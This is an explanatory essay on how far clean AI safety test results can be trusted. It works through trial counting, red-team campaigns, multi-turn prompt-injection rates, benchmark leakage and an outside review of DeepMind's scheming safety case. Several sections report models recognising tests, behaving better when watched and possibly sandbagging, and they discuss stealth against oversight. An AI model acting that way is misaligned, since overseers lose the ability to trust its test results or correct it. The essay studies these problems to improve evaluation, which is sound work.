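Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The test produced 1,640 responses, but readers can't work out what share of them was harmful, because Anthropic counted prompts rather than responses. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were bad. The share of harmful responses matters more to users than the number of prompts, because users receive responses.

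Expert attacks require another way of counting trials. In an *adaptive campaign*, a tester (a red-teamer) tries to break the model by choosing each prompt based on the last reply. A hundred such prompts count as one trial because they all follow from the same person's line of attack. If that person has overlooked a weakness, the hundredth prompt is likely to miss it too. To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different tester who hasn't seen the first one's notes. Kaur thinks developers are most likely to misuse this kind of analysis in their own favour by counting each prompt as a trial.

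### Searching for failures

A red-teamer could fairly object that this reasoning applies only to testers who send a list of prompts and wait for the results. A good expert who actively looks for failures may find in a day what random prompts would not turn up in a year. On this view, developers need better testers rather than 92,097 prompts.

Kaur's own method supports part of the objection. Suppose a campaign would find a harmful reply in 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as far, assuming the unsafe model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one does so half as often. Three such campaigns that find nothing would be enough to shift the odds a hundredfold. The limit on testing is therefore much tighter for undirected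 prompts than for skilled attacks.

The percentages in this example are illustrative, and the whole gain depends on them. A campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones has almost the same success rate as the first but is much less useful. Five clean results from campaigns like this are weaker evidence than one from a campaign like the first. If the testers can break every model, safe or not, a rare failure to break one gives the developer no evidence about its safety.

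To find out how good a campaign is, the developer needs a *positive control*, a model it knows has the dangerous ability or fault. Without one, a null result might mean that the model is safe or that these testers never find anything. For the medical assistant, the developer could train a version that recommends a dangerous dose in certain rare circumstances and ask the testers, who don't know which version they have, to find the problem. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers find the problem.

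A few successes are not enough to show that testers find faults reliably. If three teams out of three find the planted fault, the true success rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a clean campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.4, compared with nine at a 90% success rate. To show a rate of at least 90%, the developer would need 29 successes in a row, each by a fresh team. The developer also needs to know how often the testers raise an alarm about acceptable models, and has to assume that the real fault is about as hard to find as the planted one. That assumption would be false if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

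Skilled attacks also suit some claims better than others. If experts try hard to get a model's help making a weapon and fail, that is the right kind of evidence that the model can't help a novice make one. But expert attacks don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, so they can't show that the rate is below 1 in 20,000. The experts may find a failure that no patient would ever encounter, or overlook one that occurs whenever someone mentions a common painkiller.

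Statistical methods can speed up the search for rare failures by a more measurable amount. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weights each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method can estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. Even a twentyfold reduction would leave 15 million of the 300 million conversations. The method also requires access to the inside of the model and a reliable way to recognise harm. It gives the rate for a particular request, and the paper reports that harmless rewording can change that rate by several orders of magnitude. The estimate will also be too low if the altered model never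 produces some kind of harmful reply that the original does.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a guided search to find harmful replies to a single prompt and adds up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of harm, since the search may have missed other harmful replies. A developer can use this figure to show that a model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. The paper's upper bound comes from ordinary sampling, so the limit described earlier still applies.

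### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme form of this problem when software began to take over flight controls, because their limit was one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer with no prior opinion would have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, found that testing a single copy against a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

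An AI developer can at least test quickly, because it can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, and a conversation that takes a patient ten minutes may take a computer a few seconds. Butler and Finelli allowed for testing that runs faster than real use. A system that handles only one input a day but needs a tenth of a second to test on each could meet their standard in about 16 months. If the medical assistant's developer could run and grade a conversation for one cent, 300 million conversations would cost $3 million, which some companies would be willing to pay.

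Money would then stop being the main obstacle. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for judging answers. If an automatic grader misses half of all dangerous medical replies, for example, the true upper bound is 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and running more conversations with the same grader won't reveal the error. More conversations also won't help if the test questions differ from what patients ask.

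Other kinds of evidence help, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even in combination they fell well short of what the most demanding requirements called for. The two calculate that if a developer has used the same methods on ten projects and all ten succeeded, an observer with no other information should still expect a 1 in 12 chance that the next one fails. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Finding and fixing faults gets slower over time because the faults that cause errors most often appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can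 hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli saw two unwelcome choices: accept a requirement low enough to test, or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini proposed making the first more tolerable by designing the surrounding system so that nobody depends on the software being nearly perfect. Guidance for Britain's nuclear industry, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants had to get the rest of their safety from separate mechanisms, preferably simple enough for engineers to analyse fully. Where this can't be done, the 2011 paper gives three options: deploy with limited confidence, don't deploy, or set a less strict requirement for the system's early life. It treats the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't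 disguise by overstating the evidence.

Many readers took the 1993 paper to mean that nobody can ever show a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Its authors replied that they had set no such limit. The limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it and how much they can spend, so a small program and a language model may have quite different limits.

For the medical assistant, one separate mechanism could be a short program that looks for a fixed list of warning signs, such as chest pain or trouble breathing, and displays the emergency number whatever the assistant writes. Another could take all doses from a table that pharmacists have checked. If these together stopped 99% of seriously harmful replies from doing damage, the assistant itself would need a failure rate of 1 in 1 million instead of 1 in 100 million, and 3 million clean conversations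 would be enough to show that. About 300 dangerous cases would be enough to support the 99% figure, provided the mechanisms handled every one correctly. The developer would have to choose those cases carefully, because the unusual symptoms missing from the list are probably also the ones the assistant is most likely to get wrong.

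## Checking that the test measures the risk

These calculations all assume that the test conversations resemble the ones patients will have. Suppose the developer of the medical assistant runs its 60,000 clean conversations in English, but 2% of its patients write in Spanish. The result puts no limit on how often the assistant fails in Spanish. If it failed every time, 400 of the 20,000 conversations in the trial would go seriously wrong, and even 100 million more English tests couldn't rule that out. The actual failure rate in Spanish is probably far lower, since a model that performs well on medical questions in one language usually does so in another, but the English test provides no evidence of that.

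Kaur points out that zero failures on test inputs puts no upper limit on failures on real inputs without some reason to link the two. The developer could supply that link by sampling test conversations in the same proportions as real use, so that about 1,200 of the 60,000 are in Spanish. It could also leave Spanish out of the deployment until it has tested Spanish conversations.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on tests in which people attack AI models, defines *measurement validity* as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading a safety evaluation as scientists read any experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports.

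### Test questions unlike real use

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur scored similarity separately by shared words and by a neural network's representation of meaning. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries. On a separate measure of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from real use. Good results on both therefore wouldn't show that a model is safe in ordinary conversations.

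Nobody designed AdvBench to resemble ordinary use, so this is less damning than it sounds. The real queries contain little of what a determined attacker would send, and the benchmarks may be much closer to such attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. The medical assistant's main danger is bad advice to honest patients, so a clean AdvBench run is nearly irrelevant to it. Its developer needs to test it on the questions patients ask, perhaps taken from the telephone advice line's records and later from the first clinics.

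Test conversations can also be too short. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes a warning from Anthropic's testing guide, *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user seeks help with a romance scam step by step while claiming to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless unless the grader reads the whole conversation.

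A study by the technology company Cisco shows how much this can matter. Its researchers sent 15 models 30,090 single hostile prompts and also held 1,456 longer conversations with them. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* and Cisco itself give these success rates for the attackers:

| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
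|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Cisco sells security products for AI, and these models are no longer the newest. The higher rates in the right-hand column aren't surprising, since a longer conversation gives an attacker more attempts. The change in the models' ranking is more troubling. Grok and Nova 2 Lite look equally vulnerable to single prompts, but in conversation one is the worst of the 15 and the other the best. A developer therefore can't estimate a model's vulnerability in conversation by multiplying its single-prompt result by a correction factor. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate.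 Simulated users don't behave exactly like real ones, and in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* Anthropic asks researchers to compare them with real usage where possible. It also tells researchers to test the product they are making claims about, since a consumer chatbot may behave differently from the same model accessed through a programming interface.

Even a test with realistic questions can miss many of a model's failures if it asks each question only once. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced 544 elementary text and image questions in November 2026 to measure whether a model answers a question and slight variations of it correctly every time, rather than just once. Suppose a model answers 97% of such questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% when it has to be right on every repeat and variant. Then the model fails at least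 one repeat or variant of 14% of the questions, and a tester who asked each question once would miss most of these failures.

The single-try figure is still the right estimate of how many patients receive a wrong answer, provided the questions are typical of what patients ask. Google's questions are not, since one is about the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. But the developer can still use the method by repeating and rewording its own medical questions to find those the assistant answers unreliably.

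### Leaked questions

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which can include published test questions. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) point to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally entered the training data. Meta's report on Llama 2 found similar contamination.

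Whether the error overstates or understates the risk depends on the test. A model that has seen the answers to a quiz on dangerous biology will look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution. But training on the harmful requests in a refusal test will make a model look safer than it is. Kaur points out that such a model may have learned to refuse particular wordings without learning to avoid the harm. Attackers have got past such refusals by changing the tense or language of the request.

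The developer can check for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the scores. If the assistant handles 99.9% of the published questions safely but only 99% of the new ones, its failure rate on the new questions is ten times higher, and the developer should use that rate. New questions eventually leak too, so Kaur wants independent bodies to keep some sets private. Google is running a public competition to collect everyday questions that current models get wrong.

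### Proxies that miss the harm

Testers can rarely observe the harm itself, so they measure something that stands in for it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide the path from a vague concern to a score into four levels. Suppose the developer claims that its assistant responds safely to people who mention suicide:

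| Level | In this claim | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Safety for a person in crisis | People mean different things by "safe" |
| Systematised concept | The reply gives no help with self-harm, takes the person seriously and directs them to human help | The definition leaves out something important, such as keeping the person talking |
| Measurement instrument | A set of conversations and rules for scoring them | The rules reward the wrong behaviour |
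| Instance-level measurements | A pass or fail for each conversation | The grader misreads a reply |

Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. A developer might count refusals, for example, because a program can recognise them easily. An assistant that refused to discuss suicide at all would score 100%, even though Anthropic considers refusing a user in crisis a failure in itself. Writing down the second level makes it clear that the refusal count measures only the first part of the definition. Anthropic measures harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal separately, so that a model can't improve its score by refusing everything.

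The developer can check whether the finished score measures safety by asking clinicians who haven't seen the scores to judge a random sample of replies. If the clinicians reject 10 of 200 replies that the grader passed as free of serious harm, the real failure rate is about 5%, a thousand times the limit of 1 in 20,000. This check matters most when the grader is an AI model. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that AI graders may pass a reply because it contains a safety notice, even if harmful information follows, and may favour longer answers and models from their own developer. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance recommends reporting how often the grader agrees with human experts and using a different model as the grader.

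This check isn't available for biological weapons, because nobody can compare scores on a virology quiz with actual attacks. The developer has to argue that the scores are linked to the risk of an attack, and *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that companies usually don't make that argument. According to the post, models often do well on these tests, and the reports give little explanation of why the results still indicate safety.

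### Lower and upper bounds on ability

OpenAI treats its test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found everything a model can do. A model might, for example, have most of the skills for a dangerous task and learn the rest from material a user supplies.

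The main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type in a public security test. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Treating 5% as the upper limit would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of 20.

Elicitation has improved since then. OpenAI now counts refusals as correct answers in some dangerous-capability tests and calls the result a "conservative upper bound", according to a passage of its system card quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 15 and gets 25 wrong. OpenAI's method would give it 75. This is the most cautious way to score refusals, but with better tools the model might still get some of the other 25 right.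 The 75 is therefore an upper bound on its score in this set-up, and its ability could be higher.

Supporting software can still make a large difference to a model's score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with specialised supporting software and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard version. Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might depend less on such software, though they were very unsure. The gap between the two scores suggests that models still depend on it for some tasks.

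Barnett and Thiergart's argument therefore holds in its strict form, but few deployment decisions need a strict upper bound. They accept that for misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Testers can have advantages, such as a version without safety training and the freedom to train it further. If a skilled team with these advantages fails to get dangerous work out of the model, but succeeds with another model known to be capable of it, that is decent evidence that amateurs will fail too, at least until better methods appear. It is weaker evidence that a government's hackers will fail. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can do everything the testers did, without a deadline.

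The argument is strongest for a model that might act harmfully on its own. The testers would then have to be better at drawing out the model's abilities than the model is at using them. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to show that they are.

A developer can also avoid the problem by assuming that its model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI treats GPT-6.2 Astra as having reached its Critical threshold for hacking and its High threshold for biology, so it has to show that its safeguards work, and no longer that the model lacks those abilities. For biology, OpenAI still needs evidence that the model has not reached the next level up.

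### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is when a model detects that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, it can pass every check described so far and still be unsafe in use.

Signs of evaluation awareness are common in recent models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more of them than in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. Anthropic looked for signs inside Claude Mythos 5.2 as well as in its written output. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with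 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo and Anthropic used different tests and methods, so their percentages don't show which company's model is more aware.

They also don't show how much the awareness affects behaviour. A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would anywhere else, in which case its results would be good evidence. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

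Researchers have tried two ways to find out. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes the first, which Anthropic used on that model in 2025. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of internal activity linked to fake or suspicious content and suppressed them. The model then mentioned being in a test much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to have caused part of the improvement in its scores. Suppression may not remove all of that awareness, so the true effect could be larger.

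OpenAI tried the second way, comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in similar situations in real use. *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests, the reverse of what most people would expect. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference partly depends on what a model thinks the test is for. A model might treat a warning in a test as an obstacle it is supposed to get round, but obey the same warning in a customer's system. A developer therefore can't assume that real behaviour is always worse than test scores suggest. But the study compared cases that OpenAI could observe in both settings, so it can't rule out harm that a model would attempt only when it expected nobody to notice.

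A model may also *sandbag*, or do worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz suspects this of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while one outside group found large improvements and another found mixed results. Mowshowitz presents sandbagging only as the best fit for this pattern, which ordinary differences between the tests would also explain. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously and discusses it in its latest risk report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

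Test awareness also weakens the evidence from a positive control, the model with a planted fault. Suppose testers find that fault 90% of the time and raise false alarms about 10% of acceptable models. A clean result then multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by nine. But if the real model recognises the test half the time and then hides its fault, the testers will catch the fault only 45% of the time, and a clean result multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Kaur calls this the sharpest form of the sandbagging concern, because the developer would still report a factor of nine.

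Some people who work closely with these tests now openly limit what they conclude from them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on awareness. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested.

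### The measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues think these problems have a common cause. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that once people know which measure is used to assess them, they start to optimise it and neglect the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over. Gasser and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in AI, because developers train directly towards good scores and a model can adapt to a test without anyone telling it to. Better tests delay the problem, but every measure becomes less reliable as developers and models optimise for it.

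They propose supervising the tests as well as the models. Regulators or independent bodies would regularly check whether scores still track the harms they stand for, use several measures instead of one combined score, and let each test lapse unless someone validates it again. They compare today's situation to that of the Hubble Space Telescope, which went into orbit with a misshapen mirror because the instruments used to verify its shape were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check.

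The essay overstates how automatic the process is. Running a test doesn't change a model's weights. The developer has to train on the questions or keep adjusting the model until the score improves, and using a private test only once largely prevents both. But keeping the questions private doesn't stop a model from recognising tests in general. OpenAI notes that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models can be obviously artificial to the next, which supports the case for expiry dates.

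One can also reply that flawed tests still catch serious faults. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol found that both had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and the company adjusted their refusals. In the company's study of warnings, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rate. Gasser and colleagues don't deny this, and say that measurement is unstable rather than useless. The reply is a convincing reason to keep testing and to act on bad results, but a much weaker reason for a developer to widen access because of a good result.

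### Discounting a doubtful result

The developer can correct for a flaw it can measure. Suppose the medical assistant showed signs that it was aware it was being tested in 43% of its 60,000 clean conversations, the share Anthropic found in its audits of Mythos 5.2. Leaving those out reduces the test to 34,200 conversations, which support 11,400 conversations with patients instead of 20,000. This limit is still generous, because it assumes that the developer spotted every case and that the remaining conversations are typical.

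Often nobody can measure the flaw. The developer can then estimate *d*, the probability that the test is blind, meaning that an unsafe model would pass it whatever happened. An unsafe model's chance of passing is then at least *d*, and an acceptable model's chance is at most 1, so a clean result can't shift the odds towards safety by a factor of more than

1/*d*

If there is a 20% chance that the test is blind (*d* = 20%), the test can shift the odds by at most a factor of five, however many conversations the developer runs. If the odds start even, the chance that the model is unsafe can't fall below about 17%. Kaur's example required a hundredfold shift, which is possible only if *d* is 1% or less.

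More tests of the same kind don't help because they share the same flaw, but a different kind of test may help. If two tests each have a 20% chance of being unable to detect the risk, for unrelated reasons, the chance that neither can detect it is 4% and the limit rises to 25. Both would fail for the same reason if the model recognised them as tests, so a second set of artificial scenarios adds less than evidence from real use or from the model's internals.

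There is no formula for *d*. The earlier paper *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For the medical assistant, these would include that the questions match what patients ask, that the grader recognises a dangerous dose, and that the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use. A well-checked assumption lowers *d*, but one supported only by the developer's word shouldn't lower it much. Bad results need less of a discount because a demonstrated ability is real even if the test misses others, although the developer should still check whether something artificial in the scenario caused a harmful reply.

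If *d* stays at 20%, the best possible clean result leaves odds of 1 to 5 that the assistant is unsafe. Releasing it then does less expected harm than delaying it only if an unsafe release would do less than five times as much damage as a needless delay. That might be true of a short trial in which a nurse reads every reply before the patient does, but it is unlikely for a service open to the public.

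## Writing the safety argument and having outsiders review it

The developer of the medical assistant now has several pieces of evidence: 60,000 clean conversations, a filter that blocked 90 out of 100 harmful replies, and a sample of grades that clinicians checked. It still has to explain why this evidence justifies letting patients use the assistant. In a safety case, the developer does this with a tree of claims. The top claim is the one it wants others to accept, that fewer than 1 in 20,000 conversations contain a seriously harmful reply. The smaller claims below together imply the top one, and the evidence for each sits at the bottom. The developer also has to argue, at every level, that the lower items are enough to support the one above.

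For example, the link from the clean test to the top claim depends on the questions being realistic, the grader being reliable, the model behaving the same way outside tests and the developer releasing the version it tested. Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each assumption. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or 81%, which leaves almost a one in five chance that the clean test doesn't support the claim.

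A *defeater* is a reason the argument may fail. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, such as a transcript in which the assistant recommends a fatal dose. Others break the link between a claim and its evidence, such as the discovery that the grader can't read Spanish. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence or narrow the claim, which in the Spanish example would mean limiting it to conversations in English. If neither is possible, the developer has to estimate the remaining risk and ask the decision-maker to accept it.

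Separate arguments, like separate tests, make up for each other's weaknesses best when they fail for unrelated reasons. The developer might add a second argument based on the table of checked doses. But if the same pharmacists wrote the grading rules and the table, one mistake could defeat both. Kaur describes an extreme case, in which a model adopts a single way of behaving in any situation it classifies as a test. All the test results then depend on which behavior it adopts, so no number of tests can reveal more about the model than that one fact does.

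According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics objected that following design rules didn't make companies assess the safety of the whole system. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Practitioners mostly think that safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence that they do. Some critics say they create false assurance because a good case is hard to write or check.

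### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the structure of that safety case and then looks for flaws in it.

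The top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had such goals. DeepMind argued for this in two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth* equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is the ability to work out the details of its own deployment and use them.
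2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

For the first step, DeepMind relied partly on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need to be at least as skilled as those people to succeed. DeepMind cited expert opinion for situational awareness and used tests for the second step.

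The first step makes the second much easier, because if harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that one is missing. Suppose the stealth tests and the awareness tests each have a 10% chance of having missed a real ability. If these errors are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is at most 1%. If either ability alone were enough for severe harm, the chance of having missed a danger could be as high as 19%. If one cause, such as deliberate underperformance, made both sets of tests fail together, that chance could be 10% even when harm requires both abilities.

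Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the results for a March 2025 preview version, which had 50 attempts at each challenge. The model solved two of the five stealth challenges, about 44% and 35% of the time, which was similar to human performance. It also solved two of the eleven awareness challenges. Its best awareness result was 42%, on a task that required giving itself access to more tools, and it failed every attempt at eight of the others. Google described the model's stealth as moderate and its awareness as poor, so the conclusion depends mostly on the awareness tests.

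No successes in 50 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of about 6% per attempt, by the same calculation as for the medical assistant. A model that thousands of employees use all day would have far more than 50 opportunities, although each failed attempt would also give someone a chance to notice.

### What the reviewers found

The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI (which also rates developers' safety policies), and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what the top claim meant before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They first read the case separately to avoid groupthink, then divided up the argument and criticised each other's work. To counter the authors'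 natural bias, they set out to show that the system was unsafe.

They listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. They objected that DeepMind expected the case to hold despite those ten, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

Several of the gaps concern what the claim covers. Each one limits the deployment that someone could reasonably approve on the strength of this argument alone:

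| Gap in the published case | Deployment it could still support |
|---|---|
| No definition of severe harm | Uses where a separate argument covers any harm that might fall below the line |
| "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind's staff or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Named teams with known tasks and permissions |
| No description of the memory, tools and monitors around the model | The model with the software the testers used, and nothing added |
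| An informal limit of four months for "immediate successors", tied to no measurable condition | The tested version, until a fixed date or the first significant change |
| No evidence of how well human oversight works | Tasks in which no single approved change could cause severe harm |

The time limit matters because the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind is trying to improve some of them. Agents are more useful when they can plan and understand their surroundings. Google also ran the stealth and awareness tests on the March preview but applied its conclusion to versions up to June.

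The last row comes from the reviewers' best-known counterexample. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The harmful change got through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it, which contradicts DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. The second example, Knight Capital, is weaker. The trading firm lost more than $460 million in 2012 after it installed faulty code, but the reviewers had defined severe harm as a loss above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital's loss doesn't meet that definition, which shows why DeepMind needed to supply one.

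DeepMind's top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. DeepMind could answer that both incidents were accidents, while its paper is about deliberate sabotage, but that would only defend a narrower claim. A misaligned model trying to cause such an outage might also need little stealth if its change looked like an honest mistake and reviewers approved it.

The reviewers also doubted that a model must supply all of its own situational awareness. An employee may describe the company's network in a prompt, and stored notes may carry that description into the next session. In one of their scenarios, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, a colleague approves the assistant's plausible change, and the new settings bring down a cloud service that hospitals and airlines use. This failure requires neither stealth nor situational awareness, so DeepMind's tests could miss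 it even if they were entirely accurate.

Nine of the eleven awareness challenges depend on whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. Only two of the five stealth challenges meaningfully supported the claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly at what these tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. They declined to publish numerical weights because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been too subjective.

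A model aware enough to recognise an awareness test might deliberately fail it. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, according to the reviewers, gave no argument for ruling it out, so its safety case is partly circular.

None of this means that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. DeepMind may also have had risk assessments that it didn't publish, and the published review includes no reply from the company. The review praises DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and attributes the gaps to the state of the field. Even with every limit in the table, the argument could have supported a useful deployment, such as letting a few named teams use the model for four months to draft code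 that people check before it runs.

### What to publish with a clean result

The reviewers want developers to say which decision a safety case is for, which parts they trust least, what evidence would overturn the conclusion and which changes would invalidate it. Kaur has a more detailed list for a single test that found no harm. The developer fills in its 22 fields for each type of harm before using the result in a safety case. The table groups the fields and gives possible entries for the medical assistant.

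| What the developer reports | Entry for the medical assistant |
|---|---|
| The harm and how it would come about | Advice likely to cause death, permanent injury or a hospital stay, given to an honest patient |
| The type of test and what counts as one trial | A fixed list of questions; one conversation is one trial |
| Exact numbers of trials and failures, and answers per question | 60,000 trials, no failures, one answer each |
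| How similar the trials are | 2,400 scenarios in 25 wordings each; assumed correlation 0.1; effective sample size about 17,600 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 1 in 20,000 if the trials are independent; about 1 in 9,900 allowing for the rewordings |
| What the test was designed to detect, and its chance of doing so | A failure rate of 1 in 10,000; about 95% |
| How strong the evidence has to be, and why | A hundredfold shift in the odds, because an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as a delay and the starting odds are even |
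| How often the test catches a model known to be unsafe, and how often it flags an acceptable one | Not measured |
| How well the test matches real use | Questions from the advice line's records, in English only |
| Results for other wordings and new kinds of attack | No failures in any wording; new attacks not tested |
| The claim the result supports | Fewer than 1 in 9,900 English conversations contain a seriously harmful reply |
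| Whether the harm may be too rare for this kind of test | No for a small trial; yes for 100 million conversations a year |

With these entries, the developer can no longer claim a rate below 1 in 20,000. The bound of 1 in 9,900 comes from a beta-binomial model, a standard way to allow for trials that resemble each other. The effective sample size gives a more conservative bound of 1 in 5,900. If the developer tolerates one harmful reply, the evidence now supports about 9,900 conversations with patients instead of 20,000. The "not measured" entry is also a problem, because readers can't judge how much the clean result means without a positive control.

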